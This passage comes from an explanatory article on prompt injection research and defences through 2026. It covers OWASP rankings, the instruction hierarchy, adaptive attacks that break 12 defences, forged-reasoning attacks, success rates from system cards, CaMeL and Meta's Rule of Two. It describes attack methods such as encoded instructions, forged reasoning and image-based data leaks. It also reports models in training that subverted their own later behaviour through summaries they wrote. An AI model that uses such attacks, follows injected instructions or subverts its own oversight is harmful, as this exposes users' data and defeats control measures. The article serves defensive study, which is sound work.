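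Endres told the 2024 audience that prompt injection's first place on the list was based on the group's research, and that Greshake had been on the team that wrote the list. The references in the October edition support the more limited claim that Greshake's work clearly informed the entry, as did other people's demonstrations, especially those involving plugins. Three of the twelve references are by Greshake or the group, and another three are from Rehberger's blog.

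MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, recorded the Bing attack as a case study in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The case study concerns the group's own demonstration, so this is also a documented example of the group's influence.

OWASP's later rankings are better evidence of agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first again in the third edition, published in August 2026. Excessive agency, which means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. This matches the group's early concern about what developers connect to a model, but security practitioners had by then seen three more years of attacks and could have reached the same view independently.

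The ranking also depends heavily on expert judgement. OWASP acknowledged in 2026 that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone. It said security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom used the attack or victims did not notice it.

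## Whether training or filtering can stop the attack: tests up to December 2026

In 2023, the BSI and OWASP advised companies to limit what an LLM could access, because neither saw a reliable way to keep hostile text from hijacking it. The Saarbrücken group had reached a similar view at the end of its longer paper, where it found a weakness in each defence then under discussion.

### The 2023 case against each defence

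OpenAI had used human ratings to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, but the group's attacks still worked on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared this kind of training to Whac-A-Mole, because new attacks appeared after developers fixed earlier ones. They also cited a theoretical result by Yotam Wolf and co-authors that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare but does not remove it completely, some prompt can still bring it out. The proof does not show how hard such a prompt is to find.

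A filter that detects only plain wording in the incoming text will miss encoded instructions like those in the group's Base64 test. In that test, the researchers had to tell Bing Chat to decode the text, but they thought later models might do so unprompted.

A second LLM could read each retrieved page first and remove any instructions. But a model that can understand an encoded instruction may also obey it. A simpler model without instruction tuning would be harder to hijack but might not understand the encoded text.

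Developers could also have a supervising model watch for attacks without reading the retrieved page. It might catch a scam, because a chatbot that asks for a password is suspicious whatever the page said. It would probably miss a false summary, because it would have to compare the summary with the source, and reading the source would let the attacker try to hijack it too.

The group was more hopeful about looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal computation, though nobody had shown that this would work against an attacker who tried to evade it. The researchers concluded that it was "currently hard to imagine a foolproof solution". They did not claim that one was impossible, and their argument did not rule out defences that make the attack much rarer. They had tested few defences directly, because companies seldom disclosed the ones they used.

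### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which describes a way to train a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message ranks highest, then the user's message, then text from tools and web pages. If a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, the model should answer as though it had never seen the lower one. The researchers treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as hostile.

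The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. It became much better at resisting attacks, including some types they had left out of the training, but it also refused some harmless requests. They wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

The method gave LLMs something like the separation Willison had wanted in 2022. But the LLMs learned this separation as a tendency, and software does not enforce it as a rule, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

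### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often tested a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which were not designed to beat it. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences in this more demanding way. Some relied on careful prompting and others on extra training, including StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data in separate channels. Four were filters. Of the remaining two, one planted a secret check and the other ran the model a second time to see whether the retrieved text had changed its behaviour.

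The researchers used automated methods to revise each attack according to how the defence responded, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks got past all 12 defences, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported success rates close to zero.

This strongly supports the group's 2023 argument about training and filters. It is limited as evidence about commercial products, because the attackers had many attempts and companies usually combine several defences. Some of the 12 defences were also designed mainly against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. But the gap between the original and new results shows that testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks reveals little about it.

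### How models confuse the roles of speakers

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined why labelling each message with its source offers so little protection. They built probes that use a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model attributes a passage to.

The probes showed that models identify the speaker by how the text sounds rather than by its label. A command on a web page is labeled as a tool result, but if it is worded like a user's request, the model represents it internally much as it would a real request. The stronger this confusion was, the more likely the attack was to succeed, and the researchers could predict that likelihood before the model produced any tokens.

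They used the finding to build an attack that imitates the model's reasoning. Current models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the attacker inserts forged reasoning into a user's prompt or a tool's output. The attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time against leading models, while the same requests without the forgery almost never succeeded. That rate applies only to this attack, not to hostile web pages in general, although Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in ordinary injections against agents.

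These results suggest that correct labels alone might not have stopped the group's attacks on its own GPT-4 application, because some of the planted text imitated the wording of system messages.

Hostile text can also come from the model itself. When an agent's context window is nearly full, the software has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. Willison describes an OpenAI report in which models in training subverted their own later behaviour by writing instructions into these summaries. In 2023, Abdelnabi and colleagues had listed self-induced injections as a possible risk for agents. A filter that checks only web pages and emails would miss them.

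### How far success rates have fallen

By 2026, AI companies were publishing the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Several used tests from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests where people attack AI systems. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one such contest on indirect prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

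The rates below come from the cards that AI companies publish about their models, some as quoted in press reports. An attacker who makes several attempts needs only one to succeed.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
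| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 8.5% in 15 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections in the company's own test, up from 96.23 per cent. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of about 18. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

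OpenAI's own test may overstate how well Astra resists attacks, because OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's attacks to measure the result. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which is more independent, the attacks' success rate fell by about two thirds, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks selected from contests held up to April 2026, so the attackers could not have tailored them to the finished model, which OpenAI released in September.

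OpenAI also placed agents in a simulated browsing task with a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs. Astra followed them in none, even though OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures.

Anthropic has reported even lower rates. The Decoder writes that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, and that attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. The companies may have used different selections of attacks, so the rates of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 8.5 per cent for Astra are not a reliable way to rank the two models.

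Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model, while better at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, got worse at resisting hostile text that users pasted in themselves. Pasted text arrives under the user's label, so training a model to resist instructions in tool results gives less protection against it.

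The available comparison for Google is older, from late 2025, and does not show how its later models perform. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92 per cent for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The falling rates are evidence against the group's early expectation that stronger models would carry out attackers' instructions more reliably. Since GPT-4, companies have trained models specifically to resist injections, and the newer models are more capable and harder to hijack.

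### Why a low average is not a guarantee

If each attempt at an attack independently has probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Opus 4.5, with p at 4.7 per cent, the formula gives about 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100.

The measured rates were lower, at 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon broke the weak scenarios but not the strong ones. An average doesn't show this difference, and an attacker who can choose the target will look for a weak one.

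According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards. A company that saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model control a screen.

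At Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21 per cent, the formula gives a 19 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. An attacker repeating a fixed set of attacks would probably do worse than that, as with Opus 4.5, though one who learned from each failure might do better. Attackers can also practise on the same model through their own accounts, then send victims only the text that worked.

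Even with no successful attacks in the 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate could be up to about 2.3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level), if the scenarios were a random sample of all the situations an attacker could create. That limit may not hold in practice, because attackers do not choose situations at random.

A small failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that summarises public news, but it is harder to accept for one that can make payments or read a company's files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

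### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Another approach is to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and design the software to limit the damage. In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL separates the decision about which actions to take from the data those actions use.

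In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker has edited.

1. A first LLM sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and document name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A second LLM reads the notes and extracts the two details. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself.
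3. The attacker's text tricks the second LLM into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before sending the email, it checks whether the recipient may read the document. The attacker may not, so the software stops and asks the user.

The attack fools the second LLM, but the attacker still does not get the document. The attacker also cannot add a new step, such as deleting a file, because the first LLM wrote the program before the notes were opened. This protection does not depend on either model detecting the attack.

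But CaMeL makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle email, banking and travel, it completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the rules about who may see what, and an overly strict rule would interrupt the user even if the address really was Bob's. CaMeL has particular trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", where the assistant cannot plan its actions before reading the untrusted text.

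CaMeL also does not prevent false summaries. A hostile email can make the second LLM misreport what the email says, even though the program still runs as planned and no private data leaves the system. The 2023 paper raised the same difficulty about supervising models.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a simpler guideline for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

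- It processes untrusted text.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The assistant in the example has all three, since it reads notes that others can edit, opens private documents and sends email. Under Meta's rule, it should not work without supervision. The developer could have the user approve each email, restrict the assistant to notes from trusted people, or let it draft messages without sending them. Each option makes the assistant less convenient, and approval works only if the user notices the wrong address.

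The rule is easier to apply than CaMeL but provides no comparable guarantee. Willison objected that an agent without access to private data can still do harm if it reads untrusted text and can make changes. For example, a hijacked agent could post false information in public.

### Greshake's work at NVIDIA

Greshake's more recent published advice also focuses on limiting the damage. In autumn 2025, he co-wrote two posts with colleagues at NVIDIA, whose AI red team attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. The recommendations are the team's, and the posts do not specify his contribution.

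The team warned against running LLM-written code without isolation. Some applications have a model write a short program, for example to draw a chart, and run it immediately. An attacker who hijacks the model can then run code on the machine, so the group's 2023 comparison with executing untrusted code becomes literally true. The team recommended running these programs in a sandbox, so that a hostile one can reach very little.

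It also advised companies to restrict access to the data that an application retrieves. If the application ignores the permissions on the original files, a user may receive information from documents they could not have opened. Companies also need to control who can add text to that data. An assistant that searches a mailbox is exposed by default, because anyone can add text to the mailbox by sending an email.

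The third recommendation was to block links and images that leak data. Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of leak at Black Hat in 2023. An application can load images only from approved sites, so the user's browser never sends the request that would deliver the data. It can also show a link's full address before the user opens it.
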